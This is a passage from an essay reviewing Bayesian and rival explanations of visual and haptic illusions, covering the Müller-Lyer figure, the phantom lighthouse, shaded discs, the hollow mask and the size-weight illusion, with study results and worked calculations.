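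The correction can also be called a reasonable bet, if patterns like these usually come from corners. This is easy to defend when the viewer sees the figure in the dark with one eye, but harder when it is on a printed page that the viewer can see is flat. Suppose a Bayesian observer assigns a 10% probability to the two lines lying at different depths, and reports the probability-weighted average of the possible lengths. For the line with tails to look 25% longer, the observer would have to think that this line, if it is a far corner, is 3.5 times as far away as the other. It seems more likely that the fins trigger the correction regardless of what else the viewer can see, which is closer to a rule applied in the wrong conditions.

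A conference poster from May 2026 also points to this conclusion. In *Differences in perceived separation in the Müller-Lyer Illusion are non-functional*, Castillo Rodriguez, DeNavas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the misjudged gap between two arrowheads also affects judgements of speed, and found that it does not. If the visual system had estimated a longer distance, an object crossing it in the same time should have looked faster.

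The bigger problem for Gregory is that the illusion doesn't need corners. It persists when semicircles replace the fins, and even when the whole figure consists of nine dots. It also occurs in touch. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, describe an experiment by Suzuki and Arashida in which blindfolded people ran a finger over raised versions of the figure. The shorter-feeling line had to be 1.3 times as long as the other to feel equal, almost the same as the ratio of 1.28 for vision. Room corners project a pattern of fins onto the retina but not onto a fingertip. The perspective explanation still has supporters, including Bach, who calls it "very convincing" in *Müller-Lyer Illusion*.

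### Fins in scanned landscapes

Howe and Purves (2005), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image-source relationships*, measured what patterns like the Müller-Lyer figure come from, rather than assuming that fins mean corners. They scanned outdoor scenes of grass, trees and gentle slopes with a laser range scanner, which gave them the distance to whatever each pixel of an image showed. They then laid templates in the shape of the figure over the images and, wherever one fitted, looked up the physical size of its source. Patterns with tails tended to come from physically longer things than patterns with arrowheads. A viewer estimating physical length should therefore guess a little higher on seeing tails.

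The scenes contained few if any human artefacts. When Howe and Purves added scenes with buildings, the bias was about the same. This result supports the inference view because it supplies the missing measurement and applies to versions of the figure that look nothing like a room.

It is less clear how well the statistics predict the size of the illusion. Blessing and Svetlik took the published curves for four versions of the figure, each with one curve for arrowheads and one for tails. For each version, they calculated how much of the area the two curves do not share. They reasoned that the more the curves differ, the stronger the illusion should be.

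| Version of the figure | Proportion of area not shared | Size of illusion, as a fraction of line length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Fins without the line | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Boxes instead of fins | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Dots | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The strongest and weakest illusions are in the right places, but the middle two are swapped. With only four versions, this is weak support. The curves are also nearly the same. If they were bell-shaped and equally wide, a 7% difference in area would put their centres less than a fifth of a standard deviation apart. That could still matter, because lengths in natural scenes vary so much. But we can't work out from the overlap how much longer a Bayesian observer would judge the line with tails to be, so the scans support the direction of the illusion better than its size.

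Purves, however, does not regard this work as evidence for Bayesian inference. *Will understanding vision require a wholly empirical paradigm?* (Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach, 2015) argues that vision never estimates the properties of objects, because images don't contain enough information to recover them. Instead, evolution and experience reinforce some responses to common patterns and not others, until a pattern's frequency predicts what people see. The paper's main example is a single line, which looks 10–15% longer when tilted about 30° from vertical than when horizontal. In scans of natural scenes, the frequencies of projected lines at different orientations follow a curve similar to that of perceived length.

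This disagreement is more about how to interpret the data than about the data themselves. A Bayesian can use the same scans, and selection for useful responses might well produce a system that behaves as if it were estimating lengths. But Purves and colleagues expect perception to differ routinely from physical measurement, so unlike someone who claims that the illusory length is optimal, they don't need to show that it is the best available estimate.

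Explanations that treat the illusion as a failure do not depend on corners or scene statistics. According to *The Muller-lyer illusion explained and its theoretical importance reconsidered* (1996), the eye and the early stages of vision gradually lose precise information about position, so the brain has to work with a weighted average of signals spread over many neurons. If two 10 cm lines have fins that reach 2 cm outward from each end on one and 2 cm inward on the other, the middles of the fins are 1 cm outside the ends of the first line and 1 cm inside the ends of the second. Suppose, purely as an example, that a blurred estimate puts each end halfway between the true end and the middle of the fins. The lines will then look 11 cm and 9 cm long, and the 2 cm difference is a fifth of the true length, not far from what Blessing and Svetlik found.

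Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013), in *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*, found the illusion in a computer model of the visual pathway the brain uses to recognise objects. They trained the model to sort lines into short and long, which it did with over 90% accuracy, but it still misjudged line lengths in the Müller-Lyer figure the way people do. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion in a model* notes that the error also grew as the angle of the fins became more acute, as it does in people.

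The strength of the illusion also depends on whether people attend to the whole figure or its details. Mundy (2014), in *Testing day*, randomly assigned 306 people to a global, local or control condition. Those in the first two spent five minutes on patterns that encouraged attention to either overall shape or detail. The illusion was then stronger in people primed for overall shape and weaker in those primed for detail. Mundy takes this as support for the theory that people compromise between the length of the line and the length of the whole figure. A Bayesian could say that the priming changed how much weight people gave to different evidence, but would not have predicted this effect from the scans.

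### Whether people learn the bias

Gregory's explanation became linked to a claim about culture. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues showed 12 drawings of the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. Residents of Evanston, Illinois, experienced the illusion strongly, while the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, seemed hardly to experience it. Segall's team suggested that people acquire the illusion by growing up among carpentered corners. Gregory cited their results, along with the case of a patient of his who had been blind from the first few months of life and gained sight after an operation about fifty years later. The patient was largely free of such illusions.

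Amir and Firestone reexamined the original reports and found the evidence much weaker than its reputation suggests. The experimenters often relied on interpreters and weren't sure what participants had been told. One admitted to an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers. The experimenters also excluded many participants for suspicious response patterns, more than half in some samples. With everyone included, the Zulu sample would have been closer to the Western ones. Carpentry also didn't predict well who saw the illusion. Only two of the non-Western samples lived mainly in round houses, and South African mine workers, who spent their days among props and rails, were among the least susceptible.

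Other cross-cultural studies don't tell a consistent story either. W. H. R. Rivers, an anthropologist working at the start of the twentieth century, found a weaker illusion among Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait than among the English, but the strongest of all among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the forests of southern India. A study in South Africa in 1970 found that rural Xhosa people were more susceptible than urban ones, the opposite of what the carpentry theory implies. There could still be real differences between cultures in how strong the illusion is, but these studies can't establish them. (Nor does the case for the Müller-Lyer figure settle the matter for other illusions. Recent tests found marked differences between rural Namibians and urban British and American people with the café wall figure.)

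The best evidence about learning comes from children who could hardly see until they had surgery. Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, tested nine children aged 8 to 16 in India. All had dense cataracts in both eyes from birth and could see little more than a hand moving close to the face, according to Scientific American's *illusions in the formerly blind*. The researchers showed them versions of the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures two days after surgery. In the Ponzo figure, two equal bars lie between converging lines, and the bar nearer to where the lines meet looks longer.

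Every child judged the line with tails to be longer, in every version of the Müller-Lyer figure. They were also susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, which is more surprising because its converging lines look like a textbook depth cue that one would expect people to have to learn. Joseph Henrich, whose work had made the cultural claim famous, objected with colleagues that the sample was tiny, the measure crude and the children's early vision uncertain. Amir and Firestone answer that nine coin tosses have only a 1 in 512 chance of all coming up heads, and that faint impressions of light and movement could hardly teach anyone the geometry of rooms. Their answer seems right, but a choice between two lines can show only that a child has the illusion, not whether it is as strong as in someone who has seen normally for ten years.

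Other findings count against a learned origin. When they touch a raised version of the figure, people blind from birth experience the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people do. The illusion is generally stronger in children than in adults, whereas a learned illusion should grow with age. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line with tails, though they had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls. Similar studies have found the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons. One study found no illusion in pet dogs, even though they live in houses.

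Experience may still adjust the illusion. In a second experiment, Blessing and Svetlik gave students 200 trials in which they chose the longer of two finned lines, with a five-second wait after each mistake. For one group, the line with arrowheads really was longer 70% of the time. Their illusion fell from 0.236 to 0.201 of the line's length. In a group that saw the opposite mixture, it rose from 0.225 to 0.234. A learned prior would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and the students may simply have learned to adjust their answers to avoid the wait.

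If the illusion is present from the start, people don't have to learn it by looking at corners. A Bayesian account could still be right, because a prior may come from evolution instead of experience. Howe and Purves used scenes without buildings partly because such scenes presumably shaped human vision. Amir and Firestone also find it plausible that evolution built these regularities into the visual system, though they don't commit to scene statistics as the cause.

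But inherited priors are harder to test. An experimenter can't give someone's ancestors different landscapes, and if new experience fails to change the illusion, that no longer counts against the theory. The range of animals and senses affected is also a problem. If guppies, pigeons and people judging by touch all show the same bias, then either the relevant statistics hold for touch and in very different environments, or these animals and senses share some rough way of measuring length. The illusion is similar in size in vision and touch, and people who are more susceptible to the visual version tend to be more susceptible to the touch version. Both findings make it more likely that rough measurement is a large part of the explanation. Many researchers now suspect that the Müller-Lyer illusion has several causes, in which case scene statistics could be one of them.

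### A lighthouse on the wrong side

An illusion would provide a cleaner test if the viewer had almost no evidence about distance, so that what they saw depended almost entirely on the prior. *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion* (Kemp, Xu and Cropper, 2026) describes one. Someone who stands at night with their back to a lighthouse and watches the beams sweep overhead and out to sea may see them as coming from a second lighthouse far out in front. Staff on Lady Elliot Island, off the coast of Australia, say that visitors routinely ask about the lighthouses offshore, though there are none. Physicists described the effect in the 1930s, but it has had little systematic study since.

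The explanation starts from how far away things usually are in each direction. Zhiyong Yang and Purves had measured this in 2003 in about a hundred scenes in Duke Forest, on the Duke University campus and inside its buildings, as innovations-report's *Laser measurements reveal biological basis of distance perception* describes. Their scans went no higher than 36° above the horizontal, too low for a beam that passes overhead. Kemp and colleagues therefore used a different set of 76 outdoor scenes, including forests, wetlands, shopping districts and residential streets. A scanner at roughly eye height had recorded distances up to 120 m. On average, the first surface it hit was farthest away straight ahead and steadily closer as the scanner pointed higher.

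From there, the argument has five steps.

1. On a dark night, the viewer can't tell a near part of the beam from a distant one, so the likelihood is the same for every distance. The posterior is then identical to the prior, and the best estimate is the average distance in that direction.
2. The far end of the beam appears close to the horizon. It may be kilometres away, but the prior puts it within some tens of metres.
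3. The part overhead really is only tens of metres away, so the viewer underestimates its distance much less.
4. A point's sideways speed is its angular speed multiplied by its distance. Underestimating the distance by some factor therefore reduces the apparent speed by the same factor, and the far end loses far more speed than the near part.
5. A rotating beam moves slowest near its source. If the far end seems to move more slowly than the near part, the viewer takes the source to be out at sea.

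A calculation shows why the viewer's position matters. In this example, the lighthouse is 30 m high and turns once every 40 seconds, and the viewer's eyes are 1.65 m above the ground. The nearest part of the beam in the model is 60° above the horizontal, about 33 m from the eyes, and the farthest visible part is 2,500 m away. The average distances in the prior are invented, 20 m at 60° and 50 m near the horizon, but their ratio is close to the one that the published result implies. When the beam points straight ahead of the viewer, the speeds in metres per second are as follows.

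| Distance in front of lighthouse | Near part, true speed | Near part, apparent speed | Far end, true speed | Far end, apparent speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.6 | 1.6 | 393 | 7.9 |
| 67 m | 13.1 | 8.0 | 403 | 8.1 |
| 300 m | 49.7 | 30.4 | 440 | 8.8 |

The far end of the beam always moves much faster than the near part. To a viewer at the foot of the lighthouse, it also looks faster, so the viewer correctly places the source behind them. At 300 m, the near part looks much faster than the far end, and the phantom lighthouse appears. The change happens where the two apparent speeds are equal, which Kemp and colleagues calculated from the real prior to be about 67 m from the lighthouse.

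The same prior predicts a simpler illusion that several writers had already reported, in which a level beam seems to bend down towards the ground. If we see each part of the beam at the average distance for its direction, the beam will appear to have the shape of the prior, which curves downwards.

The usual explanation of the phantom, which Kemp and colleagues call naive projection, relies on perspective alone. In a flat picture of the scene, successive positions of the beam converge towards a point in front of the viewer, and people mistake this for convergence in the world. But the beams converge in the picture as soon as the viewer takes one step forward from directly under the lamp, so on this account the illusion should begin at about 0 m.

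The 67 m figure depends on modelling choices. If viewers have slightly informative evidence about distance, as accurate as people's judgments of distances of about 30 m in an experiment on a lawn, the switch comes at 120 m. If they choose the distance with the most probability around it instead of the average, it comes at 54 m. Making the beam visible out to 10,000 m only lowers the figure to 65 m. The theory therefore predicts a switch at roughly 50 to 120 m, well above zero but far below the 1 km and 4 km at which earlier writers reported the phantom.

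### The test in virtual reality

Kemp and colleagues tested this with a virtual 30 m lighthouse. Thirty-one students wore a headset that showed a narrow white beam rotating above them in complete darkness. A spotlight lit only part of it, so people who turned round couldn't see where the beam came from. The researchers excluded one person for unusually long response times.

In one task, participants said whether the source was in front of or behind them, and the computer moved the lighthouse nearer or farther depending on the answer, in smaller and smaller steps. In the other, they adjusted the distance themselves until the beam seemed to sweep over their heads horizontally. The median switching point was 75 m in the first task and 112.5 m in the second. Under the statistical model, the average switching point in the first task had a 95% probability of lying between 51 and 95 m (the 95% credible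 interval). For the second task, the interval was 31 to 104 m, or 67 to 153 m without a few settings below 1 m that may have come from people playing with the controls. All three intervals include 67 m and exclude zero.

This counts against the simplest version of the perspective account. It is less decisive against a version in which people have to notice the convergence before it fools them, because that version would also have a switching point above zero, although nobody has worked out where. Both tasks also used starting distances of 30 m and 150 m. Someone who answered at random would probably end up around those values, which average 90 m, so the procedure may have contributed to the agreement. Individual answers varied a great deal.

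The bending beam provides some independent support. Participants had to tilt a stationary beam upwards by about 10° before it looked level, which the perspective account does not explain. The theory failed on another prediction, that a level beam viewed from the side should also seem to curve towards the viewer. One task gave a median correction of 11.5° in the expected direction, and the other gave 7.8° in the opposite direction. Kemp and colleagues think these data are unreliable because people found the judgement difficult, but they accept that their model would be seriously challenged if a careful experiment with a real beam did not find the effect.

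Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction of 50 to 100 m. They did not yet have the scans, so they used a prior from artificial scenes made of rectangles, which suggested about 75 m. The prediction of 67 m came after the results were in. It has no adjustable numbers, and nobody fitted the prior to the illusion, so it is still much more convincing than the slow-motion prior was. But it is not quite a forecast, because the researchers chose the scans and the main assumptions when they already knew the answer.

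The prior is also somewhat suspect because it describes the distances of surfaces, and a beam of light in an open sky is not a surface. In addition, the scanner could not measure beyond 120 m, so the model can't place any part of the beam farther away than that, but Kemp has seen phantoms that seemed to be tens of kilometres from the real lighthouse. The model avoids this problem by predicting only which end of the beam people take to be the source, not how far away they think it is.

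Changing the height of the lighthouse would be a stricter test. With the same prior and no new assumptions, the model predicts the switch at 78 m for a 34 m lighthouse and at 89 m for a 38 m one, the height of the light on Lady Elliot Island. If people's answers moved outwards by the predicted amounts, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to the starting distances or a lucky choice of scans.

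## Shaded discs and the hollow mask

Laboratory attempts to change people's expectations about speed and line length have had mixed results. Researchers have had more success changing the assumption that light comes from above, which determines whether a shaded disc looks like a bump or a dent. They have also compared groups of people who may already have different priors, often by showing them the inside of a mask.

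### Bumps, dents and the direction of light

A grey disc that is bright at the top and fades to dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. The shading alone makes both equally likely, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Most people see a bump, but see a dent if they turn the page upside down.

In 1992 the psychologists Kleffner and Ramachandran varied the shading and concluded that the visual system assumes that there is only one light source and that it is above. They also found that people were slower and less accurate at picking out shapes that seemed to be lit from the side, where assuming light from above doesn't help. In *I Think, Therefore I Err* (2005), Gigerenzer counts the illusion as a "good" error and adds that "above" here means towards the top of the retinal image, not away from the ground.

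Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, turned this into a Bayesian model. Let θ be the direction in which a disc is brightest, and μ the direction from which the observer expects light, both measured from vertical. A bump requires light from θ and a dent requires light from the opposite direction, so the odds of a bump are the prior for the first direction divided by the prior for the second. If the prior is a bell curve wrapped around a circle, then

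P(bump) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2κ·cos(θ − μ)))

where κ is larger when the observer expects light from μ more firmly. With κ = 1 and light expected from directly overhead, a disc that is brightest at the top looks like a bump 88% of the time, and one that is brightest at the side 50% of the time. If the expected direction moves 10° towards that side, the first figure hardly changes but the second rises to 59%. Discs that seem to be lit from the side are therefore the best ones for detecting a change in the prior.

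The model fitted people's answers well, but it assumes that they choose "bump" or "dent" in proportion to each shape's probability. Someone who always chose the likelier shape would be wrong less often.

The prior also matches the world imperfectly. On average, people expect light to come from somewhat left of vertical, and nobody has a good explanation for this. Reading habits may contribute, since Hebrew readers show the leftward bias weakly or not at all. The prior isn't strong either. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, describes an experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues in which barely visible lighting cues, such as faint shadows, overrode it.

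### Teaching people a different light

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tried to change the prior through touch. Observers first looked at shaded discs with one eye and judged whether each was a bump or a dent, which showed where they assumed the light was. During training they could also feel the discs, using a device that simulated solid shapes. The shapes they felt matched light from 30° to one side of the direction they had assumed, so some discs that looked like bumps felt like dents. Afterwards, they judged the discs by sight alone again.

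Observers' assumed light direction had moved towards the trained one. *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children* (Croydon, Karaminis and colleagues, 2017) puts the shift at about 10° after an hour and a half of training.

The shift also affected a task that the observers had not trained on, in which they saw a picture of a folded card and judged which of its two sides was the lighter shade. If light comes from the left, the side facing left receives more of it, so that side must be made of darker material if both sides send the same amount of light to the eye.

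This is better evidence than a fitted model because Adams, Graf and Ernst changed people's experience of light and predicted which way their judgements would move, whereas Stocker and Simoncelli had only inferred a speed prior from people's choices. The card result makes it harder to argue that people had just learned to answer "dent" to certain discs, because nobody had given them feedback about cards or shades of grey. It also comes close to the test across tasks that Stocker and Simoncelli had asked for.

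A similar experiment has worked for motion. Lines that drift at an angle to their length tend to look as if they are moving perpendicular to it, which is the slowest of the possible motions. According to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, people who spent several days watching lines move at 8 degrees per second gradually lost this bias when tested at 4 degrees per second, and then developed the opposite bias. A control group that saw only the slower speed did not change.

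### What the training changed

The 2010 study tested how people learn a new light direction. One group of 11 learned by touch while looking with one eye. Another 11 touched the discs while looking with both eyes, so they could also see the true depth. A third group of 10 didn't touch anything, but saw the true depth at intervals matched to when someone in the first group had been touching a disc.

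The first and third groups learned about equally well. The second learned much less and showed no reliable change on the first day, even though it had the most information. Adams and colleagues attribute this to an "oops" factor. People in the second group could see the right shape from the start, so they never had to correct a mistake.

That may be a sensible way to save effort, but the second group had at least as much evidence about the light as the others, and an ideal learner would have updated its prior whether or not it had first made a mistake.

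Surprisingly, the effect of the training also persisted when fourteen people from the first two groups were tested again over the following week, despite days of ordinary overhead light. This helps against an objection raised by *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, which found that touch changed how surfaces looked only briefly, probably because people just gave touch more weight at the time. But the persistence also suggests that people had learned about the light in one laboratory and kept their usual prior for everywhere else. *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* (Kerrigan and Adams, 2013) showed that people can do this. After a few hours of training, observers expected light from roughly overhead when the lighting was red, and from a direction 10° away when it was green.

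It is reasonable to have different expectations in different places, but harder to defend having different expectations for different tasks in the same place, because the light comes from the same direction whether someone is judging colour or shape. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, found that training changed the light direction people assumed when judging shape, but not the one they relied on when searching for an odd disc among others.

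*Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa, 2021) compared the light directions people assume when judging shape and lightness, in 20 Japanese speakers and 20 speakers of mostly European languages. When judging shape, the Japanese speakers assumed on average that light came from 22° left of vertical, and the other group from 15° left. When judging which of two identical panels looked darker, both groups assumed light from almost directly overhead. A person's assumed direction in one task did not predict their direction in the other in either group. With only 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but the difference between the average directions in the two tasks is clear. An earlier study by Adams found that people's assumed light directions did agree across tasks, but its participants judged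 whether a difference in brightness came from the lighting or the surface, not how dark the surface looked.

The 2004 experiment shows that experience can change the illusion and that the change can spread to another task, but it doesn't show that every part of vision uses the same assumption about light, as a simple Bayesian model implies.

Longer experience may also change the bias towards light from above. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* compared novices with experts who were used to aerial images lit from below. The experts had a weaker bias, and some had the opposite one. But the study was small, the difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test, and people who see such images correctly may be more likely to become experts. Chickens seem less flexible. In an early experiment, birds raised in cages lit from below still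 behaved as if light came from above.

### Why a hollow face looks solid

The inside of a mask usually looks like a normal face with its nose pointing outwards, even to people who know that it is hollow. The illusion persists in viewers with two good eyes, even though the differences between their two views, called binocular disparity, show that the nose is farther away than the cheeks. If the mask is lit from above, the light-from-above prior also counts against the illusion, because seeing a normal face means accepting that the light comes from below.

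For a Bayesian, the prior in favour of normal faces must outweigh all this. How strong it has to be depends on the viewing distance, because disparity fades quickly as the mask gets farther away. If δ is the disparity between nose and cheeks, then roughly

δ = distance between the eyes × depth of the face / (viewing distance)²

For eyes 6.3 cm apart and a nose 5 cm deep, the disparity δ is about 10.8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) at 1 m and 2.7 at 2 m. A solid face would give the same disparity with the opposite sign. If measurement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a typical measurement favours the hollow shape by odds of e^(2δ²/σ²) to one. If σ is 3 arcminutes, the odds are about 200 billion to one at 1 m, 170 to one at 1.5 m and 5 to one at 2 m.

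Suppose the viewer's prior favours solid faces by a million to one, which may be reasonable for someone who has seen countless faces but hardly ever the inside of one. The mask should look hollow up close and solid beyond about 1.2 m. With a prior of only a thousand to one, the switch would come at about 1.4 m. Halving the noise while keeping the million-to-one prior would move the switch to about 1.7 m. The distance at which the illusion begins is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the prior unless someone has also measured the noise.

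Real viewers behave roughly like this. Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, report that a mask looks hollow at close range and solid from farther away. Closing one eye and looking through a pinhole each strengthen the illusion, and their effects add up. The pinhole removes the blur that normally helps viewers judge distance. A Bayesian model predicts that weaker evidence will strengthen the illusion, but so does any theory in which depth cues compete with an assumption about faces.

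One rival explanation of the hollow mask illusion is that people prefer to see any ambiguous shape as convex. They do have this preference, but it seems too weak to explain the illusion. Discs that are dark at the top generally look like dents, so the light-from-above prior overrides the preference for convex shapes, and a faint shadow overrides that prior. The convexity preference therefore seems unlikely to override binocular disparity, unless it is much stronger for large, complicated objects than for discs.

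A preference for convexity also can't explain reverspectives, painted reliefs in which the parts that stick out towards the viewer depict the most distant parts of the scene. From far enough away, viewers see the projecting parts as receding, the opposite of what that preference would produce. Depth can therefore appear reversed without a face. *Hughes's Reverspectives* attributes the illusion to experience with perspective, which outweighs both binocular disparity and the cues from the viewer's own movement.

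The other rival explanation is that the visual system gives disparity too little weight when disparity conflicts with everything else. In laboratory tests, people can often detect disparities well below one arcminute. If σ were only half an arcminute, the million-to-one prior in the example would outweigh the disparity only once the mask was almost 3 m away. Anyone who saw the illusion from much closer would need a far stronger prior or would be discounting good evidence. A Bayesian could justify some discounting by arguing that disparity is occasionally misleading, but would have to specify how often it misleads.

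Eye movements show that the visual system still uses some disparity information. Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, asked people to look at the tip of the nose on virtual masks. With a hollow mask, their eyes turned inwards or outwards towards the nose's apparent depth, but they did so later than with a normal mask and only about half as far.

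### Weaker illusions in schizophrenia

Some people, including many with schizophrenia, are less susceptible to the hollow mask illusion. Since the late 1980s, researchers have often taken this to mean that prior knowledge has less influence on what these patients see. The idea is attractive because it might also help to explain hallucinations and delusions, and because patients who resist an illusion are doing better than the controls.

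Notredame, Pins and colleagues (2014), in *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia*, list seven studies of illusions of reversed depth in people with schizophrenia or a first episode of psychosis. All seven found that the illusion was weaker in patients than in healthy controls. Most were small, with 10 to 30 patients, but the largest had two groups of 75. In one study of 30 patients, the 15 with the most severe symptoms seemed to account for the whole effect. *A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia* also concludes that most studies, across many kinds of illusion, have found patients less susceptible.

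Patients can score better than healthy people on an illusion test just by guessing, though. If healthy people nearly always call a hollow mask solid, a patient who guesses will be right more often. The better scores are evidence about priors only if patients also judge ordinary solid masks accurately.

Even if the effect is real, a weaker prior may not be the right explanation. In one study of 10 patients, the difference from controls was clear in the first week in hospital but no longer significant by discharge. A night without sleep, alcohol withdrawal and the main active ingredient of cannabis all weaken the illusion in people without schizophrenia, and *State anxiety influences P300 and P600 event-related potentials over parietal regions* notes that people with anxiety are also less susceptible. People don't forget overnight that faces are solid, so these conditions more plausibly change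 how the brain uses that knowledge.

But that is a bigger departure from the Bayesian model than it sounds. In a discussion of autism in *The role of priors in Bayesian models of perception*, Teufel, Subramaniam and Fletcher (2013) point out that Bayes' rule fixes how a prior and a likelihood combine. A brain that has the right prior but gives it too little influence is not following the rule.

The evidence reaching patients' eyes may also differ. *Impaired Binocular Depth Perception in First-Episode Drug-Naive Patients With Schizophrenia* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports a standard test of stereoscopic vision in 17 patients who had never taken medication, 31 long-term patients and 40 healthy people. Both patient groups did worse than the healthy group. Other things being equal, poorer depth perception should make the hollow mask more convincing, so a weaker prior would have to more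 than offset this effect to weaken the illusion. In the numerical example, if noise rose by 20%, the prior would have to fall from a million to one to about 15,000 to one just to keep the illusion starting at the same distance.

Patients also don't seem to have weaker priors in general. Notredame and colleagues describe a study of 38 patients who were less susceptible than controls to the Ponzo illusion but more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer. *Perceptual integration of head and eye cues to gaze direction in schizophrenia* found that patients had a normal Wollaston illusion, in which the angle of the head changes where the eyes seem to be looking. Faces may also stir emotions that affect patients differently, so *Hughes's Reverspectives* recommends testing patients with painted scenes instead.

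### Would weaker priors make perception more accurate?

In 2012 the psychologists Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr made a similar proposal about autism. They suggested that autistic people have broader priors, which pull perception less towards what is usual, and therefore see the world more accurately. The title of their article refers to the world becoming "too real".

Teufel and colleagues reply that this gets Bayesian statistics backwards, since a prior that suits the environment reduces error on average. A weak prior helps only where the usual one is misleading, as in an experiment designed to produce an illusion. In the earlier Gaussian example, an observer who assumed the world's variance was 16 instead of 4 would have a squared error of 4 when the true value was 6, compared with 10 for an observer with the right prior. But averaged across all the values that occur, the first observer's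 error would be 2.72 and the second's would be 2.

This reply seems to refute the general claim about accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether autistic people have broader priors. The evidence from illusions that they do is weak. Pellicano and Burr relied mainly on a 1996 finding that autistic children were less susceptible to some illusions, and Teufel and colleagues cite several later studies that failed to replicate it.

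Croydon and colleagues, including Pellicano and Burr, tested the idea with the light-from-above prior. They showed 18 autistic and 18 typical children, aged 7 to 14, a honeycomb of shaded hexagons in 24 orientations. The children told a cartoon bee whether the middle cell was empty. On average, the autistic children assumed that light came from 12.7° left of vertical, the typical children from 12.5° and 15 adults from 12.1°. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the groups by about 6.6 to 1.

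However, these figures compare where the children expected the light to be (μ in the model above), while Pellicano and Burr's claim was about how firmly people hold such expectations (κ). Two children could both expect light from 12° left of vertical even if one had a much broader prior. They would differ in how consistently they called the cell full or empty as the honeycomb turned. The result makes it unlikely that autistic children lack the prior, but it is much weaker evidence that they hold it as firmly as other children do.

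An experiment on time is a better test because it measured noise as well as bias. As Croydon and colleagues describe it, Karaminis and colleagues asked autistic and typical children to reproduce time intervals, a task in which people tend to drift towards the average interval. In a separate task, they measured how well each child could tell intervals apart, then used a Bayesian model to predict how far the children should drift. The autistic children were less precise, so they should have relied more on the average, but they drifted much less than the model predicted. This supports Pellicano and Burr's suggestion that autistic people make less use of priors, but not their claim about accuracy, because according to the model these children would have made smaller errors if they had relied more on the average.

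## The small object that feels heavier

In most of the illusions so far, perception shifts towards what people expect, so a Bayesian can at least say that a prior is involved. In the size-weight illusion, perception shifts away from what people expect. When they lift two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier, although they expected it to be lighter. Charpentier described the effect in 1891. It persists when people know that the weights are equal, and *Size, weight, and expectations* notes that it also occurs when they lift the objects with strings and pulleys. In the related material-weight illusion, two objects have the same size and weight, but the one that looks like metal feels lighter than the one that looks like polystyrene.

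### Why the simple model fails

The Gaussian formula predicts the opposite of both illusions. Suppose that two objects each weigh 400 g, and that from their sizes a person expects one to weigh 300 g and the other 500 g. If the expectation and the feeling of weight are equally precise, V / (V + N) is one half, and the average estimates are

small object: 300 + ½ × (400 − 300) = 350 g

large object: 500 + ½ × (400 − 500) = 450 g

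The small object should feel 100 g lighter. A more precise sense of weight would shrink this difference but could never reverse it, because V / (V + N) can't exceed 1. For the small object to feel like 420 g and the large one like 380 g, the fraction would have to be 1.2, which would mean the person exaggerates the difference between the expected and sensed weights instead of discounting it.

Flanagan Lab's *Distinct sensorimotor and perceptual weight memories* reports that people still experienced the illusion after a few lifts, when they had matched their forces to the true weights. This counts against an older explanation, that a large object might feel light because people lift it with more force and it comes up too easily.

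Brayanov and Smith (2010), in *Bayesian and "Anti-Bayesian" Biases in Sensory Integration for Action and Perception*, compared the weight people perceive with the weight their movements allow for. Participants held one hand steady while their other hand lifted an object off it. The supporting arm has to reduce its upward push at the right moment and by the right amount, so any movement of the hand shows what weight the motor system was prepared for. That weight lay between the true weight and the one the object's size suggested, as the formula predicts. When participants in the same study compared two weights, their judgements moved away from the expected weight. Brayanov and Smith called this bias "anti-Bayesian" and concluded that the nervous system combines expectations with sensation in two different ways.

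This makes it hard to argue that people simply have the wrong expectation, because the motor system evidently has a sensible one and uses it in the normal Bayesian way. To show that perceived weight is also optimal, a Bayesian has to change the prior or the likelihood, and researchers have tried both.

### Three hypotheses about density

Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, changed the prior. They propose that people who compare two weights also infer how the objects' densities compare. For cubes that look alike, the model assigns a prior probability of 0.8 to the cubes being equally dense, 0.15 to the smaller one being denser, and 0.05 to the larger one being denser.

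1. Each hypothesis predicts a ratio of weights. If the densities are equal, a cube half the size should weigh half as much. If the larger cube is denser, the small one should weigh even less. If the smaller cube is denser, it might weigh as much as the larger one or more.
2. The person lifts the cubes, and they seem to weigh about the same. Only "smaller is denser" fits this well.
3. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities. Suppose this evidence is 20 times as probable if the smaller cube is denser as it is if the densities are equal, and negligible if the larger cube is denser. The odds are then 0.15 × 20 to 0.8, which gives "smaller is denser" a probability of 79%.
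4. The perceived ratio moves towards what this hypothesis predicts, which is that the smaller cube is heavier.

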